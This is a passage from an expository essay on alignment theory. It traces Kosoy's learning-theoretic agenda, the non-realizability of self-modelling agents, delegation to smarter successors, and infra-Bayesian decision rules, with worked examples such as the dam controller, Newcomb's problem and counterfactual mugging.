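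Kusum also shows how to turn a gambler into a hypothesis by shifting the learner's forecast slightly towards the outcome the gambler would bet on. If the gambler could grow its wealth without limit by staking a small fraction of it each time, this hypothesis would outpredict the learner by an unbounded margin, which the bounded-loss guarantee rules out. The market and the mixture are therefore more alike than they first appear. Gamblers have an advantage over ordinary Bayesian hypotheses because they have access to the forecast before they bet, and the reflective oracle gives hypotheses the same access.

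## 2018–2023: reflection restated as a prior that cannot contain the truth

Kosoy's 2017 forecaster could learn a rule about part of its observations even when the rest was too complex to model. In 2018, Kosoy made these incomplete models part of the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The agenda restates problems of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) in terms of hypotheses, priors and regret. One of these problems is how an agent can learn about a world that contains agents like itself.

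Kosoy called this problem irreflexivity. AIXI has no performance guarantee in a world that contains another AIXI, and simple changes to its prior don't help, because the new prior still contains only hypotheses simpler than the agent that uses it. Kosoy pointed out the apparent paradox that an agent's hypotheses must be computationally simpler than the agent, but the universe must be more complex than the agent. Kosoy saw incomplete models as the solution.

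Demski and Garrabrant's survey appeared later that year as a series of posts, and in 2019 as a paper. They compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store even one accurate hypothesis about it.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the problems of embedded agency into four groups. Realizability belongs to "embedded world-models", together with logical uncertainty. Vingean reflection belongs to "robust delegation", together with the questions of how a successor could learn its designer's goals and whether it would let the designer correct it. MIRI's earlier research agenda had a similar division. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the groups overlap and are parts of one problem, how an agent can be embedded in its environment. But they don't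 derive Vingean reflection from the failure of realizability.

Kosoy came closer to doing so in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how much non-realizability matters for alignment. One reason Kosoy gave was that an agent that improves itself has to think about itself, which "very quickly leads you to problems of non-realizability" because no agent can have a perfect model of itself. Kosoy added that one can view this as a special case of non-realizability. The answer concerned self-improving agents in general and didn't mention Vingean reflection by name, so reading it as a restatement of MIRI's problem takes some interpretation.

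Demski and Garrabrant give size as the main reason an agent can't have a perfect model of itself. Kosoy, answering Filan, attributed this partly to limited computing power and partly to an agent's ability to hear a prediction and then defy it.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that modelled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail. This self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

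An agent can't fully model an environment that contains it if the model is an inventory of possible states. Suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of memory, and recording the state of everything else in the room takes another million bits. The room and robot together have 2^1,001,000 possible states, while the memory has only 2^1,000, so the robot can't store a separate record for each possible state.

But a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. In John Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world of square cells, each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules take only a few sentences, and some small starting patterns grow forever. People have also built working computers out of Life patterns. In principle, then, an agent inside such a world could store the rules and the starting pattern of the whole world.

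A description can also include the agent without requiring an endless series of models within models. Quines, for example, are programs that print their own complete source code. A quine contains a template of itself with a gap, and instructions for filling the gap with a copy of the template, so the template doesn't need to contain another full copy of the program.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a small agent might know the true physics but not all of its consequences. Their size argument therefore shows that an agent can't store every detail of its world, but it doesn't show that the agent's hypothesis class excludes the truth.

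Some worlds have no short description. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are too few shorter strings to encode them all. If the starting state of the world is like a typical string, no agent inside that world can store it. However, a Bayesian hypothesis can assign probabilities to details instead of listing them. "Each of these million bits is the result of a fair coin flip" is a short hypothesis. If the bits did come from fair coin flips, the hypothesis is true, and the agent can include it in its hypothesis class without knowing the bits.

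The size argument is even weaker for a successor. A designer that writes its successor's code must have room for that code, and an improved program may be shorter than the original. In the dam example, agent A had controller B's code but lacked the time to run it.

### What it costs to use a hypothesis

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the 2023 update of Kosoy's programme, gives a fuller version of the argument from computing power. A realistic agent can't consider every computable environment. For it to come close to the best behaviour under its prior, there must typically be a practical way to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis, which usually means that each hypothesis must also be practical to simulate. Every hypothesis then takes fairly little computation, and there is no longer any reason to assume that the true environment is one of them.

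Suppose an agent's hypotheses are all the 20-bit programs, and it runs each for a million steps before making a forecast. There are about a million such programs, so each forecast takes about a trillion steps. A hypothesis that simulated a world containing this agent step by step would have to reproduce those trillion steps within its limit of a million. Raising the limit doesn't help, because if each hypothesis may run ten times as long, the agent also takes ten times as long. It still needs about a million times as many steps as any hypothesis is allowed. In general, with ℓ-bit programs that run for t steps each, the agent needs about 2^ℓ · t steps, and each hypothesis has only t.

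A successor that needs as much computation as its designer doesn't fit into the class either, and one that is smarter because it does more computation is even further from fitting. A successor that is smarter because it has a better algorithm might fit, but in this example it would have to run on about a millionth of the computation its designer uses.

The calculation assumes that a hypothesis has to go through the agent's steps one by one. But it only has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, which can sometimes be done faster. A program could add up the numbers from one to a billion one at a time, or get the same answer with one multiplication and a halving. A chess program might think for an hour before playing the only legal move, which a hypothesis could predict from the rules alone. Complexity theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcuts, but an agent's decisions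 aren't necessarily among them.

The diagonal argument partly fills this gap. An environment that computes the learner's forecast and then does the opposite needs only slightly more computation than the learner, and no faster way of computing it can put it in the class. The class therefore always lacks some environment that needs about as much computation as the learner. That environment is likely to be the agent itself or its successor only when they behave in complicated ways that nobody knows how to predict with little computation, and even then the argument doesn't prove it.

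The calculation also assumes that the agent runs each hypothesis separately, but many learning methods don't. For example, a program can fit a linear rule with 1,000 coefficients by solving a system of equations instead of trying each of the infinitely many possible rules. That takes very roughly a billion steps, while applying the finished rule takes about a thousand multiplications. In 2018, Kosoy distinguished algorithms whose running time grows with the number of hypotheses from more efficient ones that handle the whole class at once. Kosoy knew of performance guarantees for the efficient kind only in narrow settings, such as environments with few states. Efficient methods can make the gap between a learner and its hypotheses much smaller, but they don't generally close it, and the program that fits linear rules, for example, isn't itself a linear rule.

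Kosoy requires each hypothesis to have a practical policy, which usually excludes more hypotheses than requiring practical simulation would. Simulating one move in a sliding-block puzzle is trivial, but solving the puzzle may take an enormous search. A footnote in the agenda gives the more general example of environments with hidden states, which a program can simulate quickly. Finding a nearly optimal policy for such an environment is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit.

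The footnote also mentions degenerate cases in which the environment is hard to simulate but the best policy is easy to find. Delegating to a smarter successor may be one of them. A person who had to win a game against Kasparov wouldn't need to predict Deep Blue's moves to see that Deep Blue should play in their place. An agent could use the hypothesis "this successor is good at running dams" without being able to simulate the successor. It could test this hypothesis against results, such as how often the town floods, though not by predicting individual decisions. So for successors, the conclusion depends on whether a hypothesis has to give detailed forecasts or only enough information to choose an action.

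### Would an approximate model do?

An agent that can't afford an exact hypothesis may be able to afford one that is nearly right. Learning theorists have a large literature on this for prediction. The usual goal there is to do about as well as the hypothesis closest to the truth, and Kosoy's 2023 agenda proposes the same goal for agents that act. Let T be the number of steps, μ the true environment, H the hypothesis class and d(μ, H) the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis, on some suitable measure. The agent's regret should then satisfy a bound of the form

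$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; f(T) + C\cdot T\cdot d(\mu, H),$$

where f(T) grows more slowly than T, and C is a constant. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, which becomes negligible per step. The second is the price of not having the truth in the class, and the agent pays it at every step. If C is 1 and the distance is 0.001, this price is at most 1,000 units of reward over a million steps.

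A bound like this would be good enough for many purposes. If the nearest hypothesis about the river is wrong by a thousandth, the dam will probably be fine. Kosoy cites one such result, by Andrea Zanette and colleagues, for a setting where the hypotheses describe the value of actions rather than the environment. But as far as Kosoy can tell, an agent that is optimal on average under its prior doesn't automatically satisfy such a bound.

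The difficulty with a smarter successor is finding a hypothesis that takes little compute and is close to the truth in the relevant sense. No weak player has a good approximation to Deep Blue if d measures errors about individual chess moves, but "Deep Blue beats beginners" is an excellent approximation if d measures errors about who wins. So allowing approximation weakens the computation argument a good deal when only the result matters, and much less when one unexpected decision could be disastrous.

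Even so, the restatement depends mainly on this argument. Unlike the size argument, it applies even if the world has a short description, and it doesn't require anyone to react to the agent's forecasts. It applies to any agent with limited computing power, provided that using a hypothesis means computing what it implies. Such an agent can write down "B runs this code", which may be true, without being able to compute the forecasts that follow from it. The truth may therefore be in the class if the class consists of descriptions, but it is missing if the class consists of forecasts that the agent can produce. Kosoy's argument uses the second reading, and it leaves open whether a missing forecast is the same as a missing reason for trust.

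### Predictions that can be overheard

Kosoy's other reason in the interview was that nobody can tell you what you will do, because you might hear the prediction and do the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example. Someone wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still being built, but the construction team will see the map and build the road differently, so any map the person draws will be wrong.

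More computing power wouldn't remove this contradiction. But it arises only if the forecast reaches the people or machines it is about and influences what they do, and if no possible forecast can come true once they have reacted.

A prediction can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose an economist forecasts a low price for wheat, and growers respond by planting something else, so wheat becomes scarce and the price turns out higher. If a forecast of f dollars leads to a price of 9 − f/2 dollars, a forecast of $4 leads to a price of $7. But a forecast of $6 is correct, even though the growers react to it too. The construction team is different because it makes sure that no map is accurate.

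In games, players often have a reason to behave like the construction team. Demski and Garrabrant point out that in ordinary machine learning, the realizability assumption may be unrealistic but is usually consistent, whereas in games it can contradict itself. Matching pennies is an example. Kosoy said in the interview that if agents in our environment are predicting us, then we can't predict them. This seems too strong as a general rule, since two drivers who each expect the other to keep left can both be right. Mutual prediction becomes a problem if one agent gains by surprising the other, or if each tries to simulate the other in full.

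A successor need not meet any of the conditions. When A works out what B would do in a flood, B isn't running yet and may never see the result. B will follow its code whatever A has predicted. If A gets the answer wrong, it will usually be because it lacked the computing power for the calculation, a failure the computation argument already explains.

There are exceptions. An agent's later self may remember the forecast, but if it still has the same goal, it has no obvious motive to defy it. A successor with different goals might gain by surprising its designer, as players in matching pennies gain by surprising each other. But MIRI's original problem arose even when the successor shared its designer's goal and wasn't trying to surprise anyone.

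Predicting oneself can also go wrong when the prediction is true. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

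Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If P is provable and the agent searches for long enough, it will take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. With enough time, the agent can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

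The agent chooses wrongly even though its statement about itself is correct. The failure comes from how the agent reasons about actions it won't take, not from a missing hypothesis. Self-reference therefore causes problems besides non-realizability, so the self-reference argument is a poor basis for treating every difficulty about reflection as a prior that omits the truth.

### Self-modification in the two agendas

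Kosoy's 2018 agenda had a short section on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself. Kosoy considered this a low priority because the idea had little rigorous support and the first highly capable systems might not work that way. Kosoy treated the dangers of self-modification mainly as traps, since an agent that has damaged its own reasoning or changed its goals may be unable to recover, rather than as a problem of missing hypotheses.

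The agenda already had a method for dealing with traps, delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent sometimes hands control to a human advisor and learns from the advisor which actions are safe. For self-modification, the agent would at first only propose changes, explaining each in ordinary language, and the advisor would decide whether to accept them. To keep the explanations honest, the agent would choose them from those the advisor might have written. The advisor would then have the role that a proof checker had in MIRI's model. This leaves open how the advisor could justifiably trust a successor smarter than both the advisor and the agent.

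Kosoy also suggested viewing self-modification as a game in which every possible version of the agent is a player. The state of the world includes which version is running, and only that version can act. If one treats every change of goals as a trap, the remaining players all want the same thing. A performance guarantee for agents that learn to play such games would then also apply to agents that modify themselves. The link with non-realizability is clearer here, because each version must learn about an environment that contains the others. Kosoy expected self-modification to become tractable once researchers solved irreflexivity and dropped the assumption that the environment can't change the agent's program.

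Kosoy also considered a series of learners A₀, A₁, A₂, …, each more powerful than the one before. Evolution, humanity, an individual person and perhaps an AI system might form such a series. The assumption would be that A₀ rarely falls into traps, that A₁ rarely does so after learning from what A₀ observed, and so on up the series. Safety would then depend on the world being favourable in this way, and no learner would have to prove anything about the next. But Kosoy conceded that it wasn't clear whether this assumption adds anything to the assumption that the prior is learnable. It also seems to presuppose much of what a designer would want to establish before running a more powerful successor.

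The 2023 agenda has no separate section on recursive self-improvement and doesn't mention Vingean reflection or Löb's theorem. Its nearest equivalent is a proposal for "metacognitive" agents, which Kosoy describes as using a form of self-improvement. Besides acting on the outside world, such an agent can run any program and observe the output. It learns about computations the way an ordinary agent learns about its surroundings, and it can use what it learns to plan better and perhaps to improve its own learning algorithm.

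A metacognitive agent could use the hypotheses that made the size argument look weak. "The outside world behaves according to this program" is a simple hypothesis even if the program would take a billion years to run, because the agent can treat the program's output as unknown. Kosoy concludes that if the world is computable, such an agent can describe it exactly, apart from its uncertainty about computations. But the agent's beliefs about computations are non-realizable, because no program can correctly answer every question about what programs do.

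Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion about logical uncertainty. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently strong sound theory, so a computable prior over mathematical statements contains no correct hypothesis. As the reasoner updates on more theorems, its beliefs may swing wildly without settling.

In the dam example, A may have a true hypothesis about the river and the controller, since both follow programs that it can write down. But its prior can't contain the truth about everything those programs compute. The restatement therefore survives the objection that a large world may have a short description, though the prior now lacks facts about computations rather than a description of the world. This version is also closer to MIRI's original setting, where the designer already had the successor's code.

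Kosoy sees an advantage in putting the uncertainty there. Running a program on a separate computer usually does no lasting harm, whereas opening the wrong gate may flood the town. An agent that survives long enough can therefore learn most facts about computations by experiment. For example, A could run B on small practice problems before giving B control of the dam. This works only as an approximation, because some programs might exploit a hardware fault and affect the outside world, and good results on small problems don't guarantee good results on large ones.

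Kosoy compares metacognitive agents with logical inductors, which form beliefs but don't pursue goals. Logical inductors also wait for theorems to arrive in a fixed order, which Kosoy calls "astronomically inefficient", while a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run. Finally, logical inductors don't use what they learn to improve how they learn. These criticisms are reasonable, but logical induction has a proved self-trust theorem, and the 2023 agenda has no comparable theorem for metacognitive agents. In a later comment on the agenda, Kosoy wrote that the framework seemed increasingly important and that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

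## 2020–2021: infra-Bayesian hypotheses

An incomplete model such as "every even bit is 0" describes only part of an agent's environment, but the result of an action may also depend on the rest. An action has one expected utility under a single probability distribution but a range of them under a set of distributions, and the ranges for two actions may overlap. Kosoy's 2017 theorem was only about forecasts, so it didn't need a rule for comparing such ranges.

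In August 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of action for agents with incomplete models. The opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa (Kosoy), describes the aim as behaving well while assuming only that the environment has some easily computed properties.

### Decisions without exact probabilities

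The idea of acting on a set of distributions is much older. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black, the other with an unknown mix of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because someone who thinks red is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn should think black is more than 50% likely.

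In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this caution. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were following a rule called maximin expected utility. The rule is to find each option's lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of probability distributions, then choose the option for which this is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for caution with an axiom about hedging. If the unknown urn could hold any mix of red and black, a bet on either colour might have no chance of winning. But someone who flips a fair coin to choose the colour has a one-half chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. The axiom allows a person to prefer this hedge even if the two bets seem equally good, which ordinary expected utility theory forbids.

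Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed a similar theory of statistics. In Walley's account, the lowest expected value of a gamble is the most a person would pay for it, and the highest is the least they would sell it for. At prices in between, they may decline to trade.

According to adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), Kosoy and Appel heard of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said they had added to earlier work by giving the update rule a new mathematical form, combining it with ideas from reinforcement learning such as regret bounds, and applying it to problems in which something predicts the agent. Others have separately brought credal sets into learning theory. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses them for data whose source varies,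 and argues that one can infer the set from several training samples instead of choosing it in advance.

Maximin would have protected the two-coin learner from its average loss of 10 cents per bet. Suppose its only hypothesis had been that heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 on every flip. Risking a dollar to win 80 cents on heads would have a worst-case expected value of 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 100 = −28 cents, and so would the same bet on tails. The learner would refuse both and lose nothing. But if the coin landed heads 60% of the time, refusing to bet on heads would cost it an average of 8 cents per flip. So an agent also needs narrower hypotheses and a way to weigh them against the broad ones.

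### A prior over credal sets

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over its hypotheses, as any Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a set. Let Mᵢ be a set of environments with prior weight ζᵢ, and let U be the agent's utility. The value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta_i \,\min_{\mu\in M_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U],$$

where the expectation is over what happens when policy π meets environment μ. The agent takes the worst case inside each hypothesis and an ordinary average across hypotheses.

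In the dam example, suppose agent A must decide whether to hand the dam to controller B for a season. If A keeps control, the town stays dry with probability 0.9. A gives weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that B keeps the town dry with probability at least 0.99, and 0.2 to a hypothesis that puts no limits on what B might do. Neither hypothesis predicts B's particular decisions. Handing over has a worst-case value of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.792, so A keeps control. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the value would be about 0.94, and A would hand over.

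One can also merge the hypotheses into a single credal set, which contains every prior-weighted average of one distribution from each hypothesis. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability that the town stays dry under B ranges from 0.792, the value calculated above, to 1 across the merged set.

If the true environment belongs to Mᵢ, then π achieves at least its worst-case value for Mᵢ, however complicated the environment is.

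In the 2021 AXRP interview, Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't also average the distributions inside each set, which would return it to ordinary probability. Kosoy replied that any average the agent could use is itself a distribution that the agent has the resources to compute. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the world has low computational complexity, which Kosoy called a "dogmatic belief" and a false one. A credal set can include distributions that no agent could compute.

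Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own posts, illustrates the difference with a betting game. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions and chooses which one to ask. The player can answer or pass. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The four combinations of true answers are equally likely, but Omega knows the answers and can predict what the player would say, so it asks a question the player would get wrong whenever there is one. A player who always answers would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and so loses $0.475 per game on average (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475).

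A Bayesian player who assumes that his answer doesn't affect the truth will always answer. Whatever joint distribution he gives to the true answers and Omega's choice, once he hears the question, either "yes" or "no" will be at least 50% likely, so answering seems to be worth at least 5 cents. An infra-Bayesian player can use the set of all distributions that fit the known odds, with Omega choosing in any way. For any answers she might plan to give, she loses on average under some distribution in the set, so she passes.

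The Bayesian could also avoid the problem by treating the game as an environment in which answering loses three times out of four. This is an ordinary hypothesis that he could learn by playing. He would have to give up the assumption that the truth is independent of his answer, but a learner that only tracks its winnings doesn't need that assumption.

Gelb's notation differs from that of the 2020 posts. A hypothesis is a "crisp causal law" Λ, which gives for each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over the agent's entire future. Gelb works with a loss L instead of a utility, so the agent chooses the policy that minimizes

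$$\sum_{\Lambda}\zeta(\Lambda)\,\max_{\theta\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\theta[L].$$

If L = 1 − U, this is the same rule.

Kosoy and Appel had already found a reason to prefer functions of the policy to sets of environments. Two different sets of environments can give the same distributions for every policy. Suppose an agent chooses action 0 or 1, and its hypothesis contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. Adding a third environment, whose outcome matches the action, doesn't change the distributions, because whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves like one of the other two.

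### Why updating each distribution separately fails

An agent that chooses its actions as it goes along, rather than following a complete policy chosen at the start, needs an update rule. Kosoy and Appel use a coin example to show that the obvious rule, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, can lead an agent to abandon its own best plan.

The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has a single hypothesis containing two environments. COPY pays 1 for naming the face that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says, but if it lands heads, the environment pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has four possible policies:

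| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the face shown | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the opposite face | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to say "tails" whichever way the coin lands. Suppose it lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so applying Bayes' rule to each leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" now earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent, although it knew before the flip that saying "heads" here would lower its worst-case expected reward from 0.5 to 0.25.

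The updated agent has forgotten what it had secured if the coin had landed tails. It would have said "tails" then, earning 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Since that branch had a probability of one half, it contributes 0.5 to the agent's expected utility in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included:

- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25.
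- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5.

The agent again prefers "tails", as it did before the flip. This agreement between earlier plans and later choices is called dynamic consistency.

The table leaves out randomized policies, one of which would do better. An agent that always says "tails" on tails, and says it three quarters of the time on heads, gets 0.625 in both environments. Kosoy and Appel exclude such policies because a random number generator is part of the world, so the environment might predict it or tamper with it. In their theory, an agent can still use a generator, but only as a possibly unreliable device in the environment.

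### The term that infradistributions carry

The general rule comes from splitting an expected utility into two parts. For an environment μ and an observation E,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[U]=\mu(E)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[U\mid E]+\underbrace{\mu(\text{not }E)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[U\mid \text{not }E]}_{b}.$$

Once the agent has observed E, its choices affect only the left part. A Bayesian with one distribution can drop b and divide by μ(E), because neither step changes which action is best. An agent with several distributions has to keep both μ(E) and b, because they may differ between distributions and so help determine which one is the worst case.

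Suppose a set contains two distributions, P and Q, and the agent sees something to which P gave a probability of 0.5 and Q a probability of 0.01. Updating each separately would discard the fact that P predicted the observation fifty times better. Weighting the updated distributions by 0.5 and 0.01, with no other correction, would be worse. If utility lies between 0 and 1, Q's weighted expected utility could never exceed 0.01, so Q would nearly always be the worst case, and the agent would try to do well under the distribution that the evidence counts against.

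The term b corrects this. If the agent expected a utility of 0.6 in the other branch under both distributions, b is 0.3 for P and 0.594 for Q. Q's total is between 0.594 and 0.604 whatever the agent does, while P's can range from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent therefore concentrates on P until P's total reaches about 0.6.

Kosoy and Appel accordingly replace each distribution with a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant utility. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs that meets some further technical conditions, and it gives a utility function U the value

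$$\min_{(m,b)}\;\big(m(U)+b\big),$$

where m(U) is the sum of U over all outcomes, weighted by m. After an update, the agent shifts and rescales these values so that a constant utility of 0 is worth 0 and a constant utility of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change how it ranks its options. A credal set is the special case in which every m adds up to 1 and every b is 0. As nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* puts it, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions.

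Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution as a rule for assigning expected values. Under a single probability distribution, the expected value of an average of two bets is the average of their expected values, but under an infradistribution it may be higher. In the interview's example of a credal set, an event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. A bet that pays 1 if the event happens is worth 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't is worth 0.55. The average of these values is 0.425. But half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain, so the combination is worth 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler allowed this preference for hedging.

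One drawback of the update rule is that it depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else, whereas a Bayesian update depends only on the prior and the observation. Suppose the agent in the coin example had mistakenly committed itself to saying "heads" if the coin landed tails. The amounts from that branch would then be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads, saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the better choice has switched, although the coin and the payoffs on heads are the same. The theory also doesn't solve the problem of calculating what the agent would have got in the branches that didn't happen, as adamShimi notes, and this calculation could be most of the work when the history is long.

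Somebody who has just seen heads might also ask why it should matter what they would have won on tails. One answer is that learning theorists judge a policy by its performance from the start, and an agent that abandons its plan at every observation can't achieve what the plan guaranteed. That seems right for an agent that learns only by observing. But an agent may also improve by thinking, and then its later judgment may be better than the original plan. The update rule, like backward induction, reproduces a policy the agent could in principle have chosen at the beginning, so by itself it gives no reason to trust a later self that reasons better.

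### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

The constant b lets an agent take account of branches that didn't happen, which also matters when something predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers an agent two boxes, and the agent may take only the first or both. The second box contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Omega predicts correctly, so agents who take only the first box get $1,000,000 and agents who take both get $1,000. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, recommends taking both because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

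An environment in reinforcement learning responds to the agent's past actions, not to its policy, so it can't directly express "Omega predicts what you will do". Kosoy and Appel instead use a set of two ordinary environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made. Plain maximin over this set wrongly favors taking both boxes. Taking one box pays $1,000,000 if Omega predicted this and nothing if it didn't, while taking both pays $1,001,000 or $1,000, so taking both has the better worst case.

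The Nirvana trick adds one rule, that if the agent ever does something other than what Omega predicted, it receives infinite utility. The possible results are now:

| Choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right and takes one box. It doesn't expect infinite utility. Since Omega never makes a mistake, nothing the agent sees will contradict the rule.

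Kosoy told AXRP that the trick began as an ad hoc idea but later turned out to have a natural interpretation. Asserting two hypotheses together means taking the distributions that their sets have in common. If the hypotheses contradict each other, their sets share no distributions, so an empty set represents something impossible. By mathematical convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinity. Giving infinite utility to a wrong prediction is therefore another way of stating that Omega cannot be wrong.

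The infinite version of the trick doesn't work with randomized policies. An agent that tossed a coin to decide would contradict any definite prediction half the time, so it would expect infinite utility. Kosoy and Appel mention an alternative in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward forever. This version fits better with learning theory but covers fewer decision problems.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent needs both the trick and the constant b. Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100), and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that sees heads and forgets about tails will refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent remembers that the tails branch contributes $500,000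 if Omega predicted payment and nothing if it predicted refusal. Since Omega's prediction is always correct in the worst case, paying is still worth $499,950 and refusing nothing, so the agent pays.

Kosoy regards these problems as a special case of non-realizability, because an agent can't describe an environment that can predict it. The method fits this view, because the hypothesis leaves Omega's prediction unspecified. However, Newcomb's problem doesn't strictly need this method. If the agent plays many times, "one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000" is an ordinary environment, and a Bayesian with this hypothesis in its class would learn to take one box. Omega may be too complex to describe, but its effect on the agent's winnings is simple. Counterfactual mugging is a better example, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, and its actions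 in that round don't reveal this. The ordinary class can't express this dependence on the agent's policy, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

The Nirvana trick fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into the boxes. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would leave the $1,000 in the second box behind. Suppose the agent would leave it behind, but would take both boxes if the first were empty. In one environment in the set, Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes even if the first were full, so it leaves the first empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so its actions never contradict the prediction and it never reaches Nirvana. Its worst case is $1,000, no better than if it had planned to take both boxes regardless.

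The trick also works if the first box is sometimes full by accident. If this happens 1% of the time, an agent willing to leave the $1,000 has a 1% chance of falsifying a wrong prediction. A 1% chance of infinite utility still has infinite expected value, so the worst case is again a correct prediction. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $1,000,000, while taking everything is worth $11,000.

Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. It requires that what happens to the agent doesn't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of occurring. Kosoy suggested that this might be an acceptable definition of a fair decision problem. The condition can be avoided by using infinitely small probabilities, or by having the agent occasionally act at random and treating the noise as part of the environment. Kosoy thought both approaches were a little "hacky".

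### Is maximin too pessimistic?

If an infra-Bayesian agent treats everything it can't predict as hostile, it might constantly prepare for disasters. People don't usually plan for the worst, such as having a stroke in the next minute, even though it could happen. Kosoy and Appel describe the worst case as chosen by an adversary called Murphy, but Murphy is only a way of picturing the minimum in the formula.

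This objection is mistaken about what the formula minimizes. The agent considers the worst expected value within a hypothesis, not the worst possible outcome. If a hypothesis caps the chance of a stroke in the next minute at one in a hundred million, a stroke is extremely unlikely even in its worst case.

A hypothesis that gives every policy a value of 0 has no effect on the agent's choices, because it adds the same amount to each policy. A hostile hypothesis matters only if some precaution would help. Suppose that working is worth 1 in normal conditions and 0 in hostile ones, while sheltering is worth 0.6 and 0.3. The agent will shelter only if it gives the hostile hypothesis a weight of more than 4/7, or about 57%.

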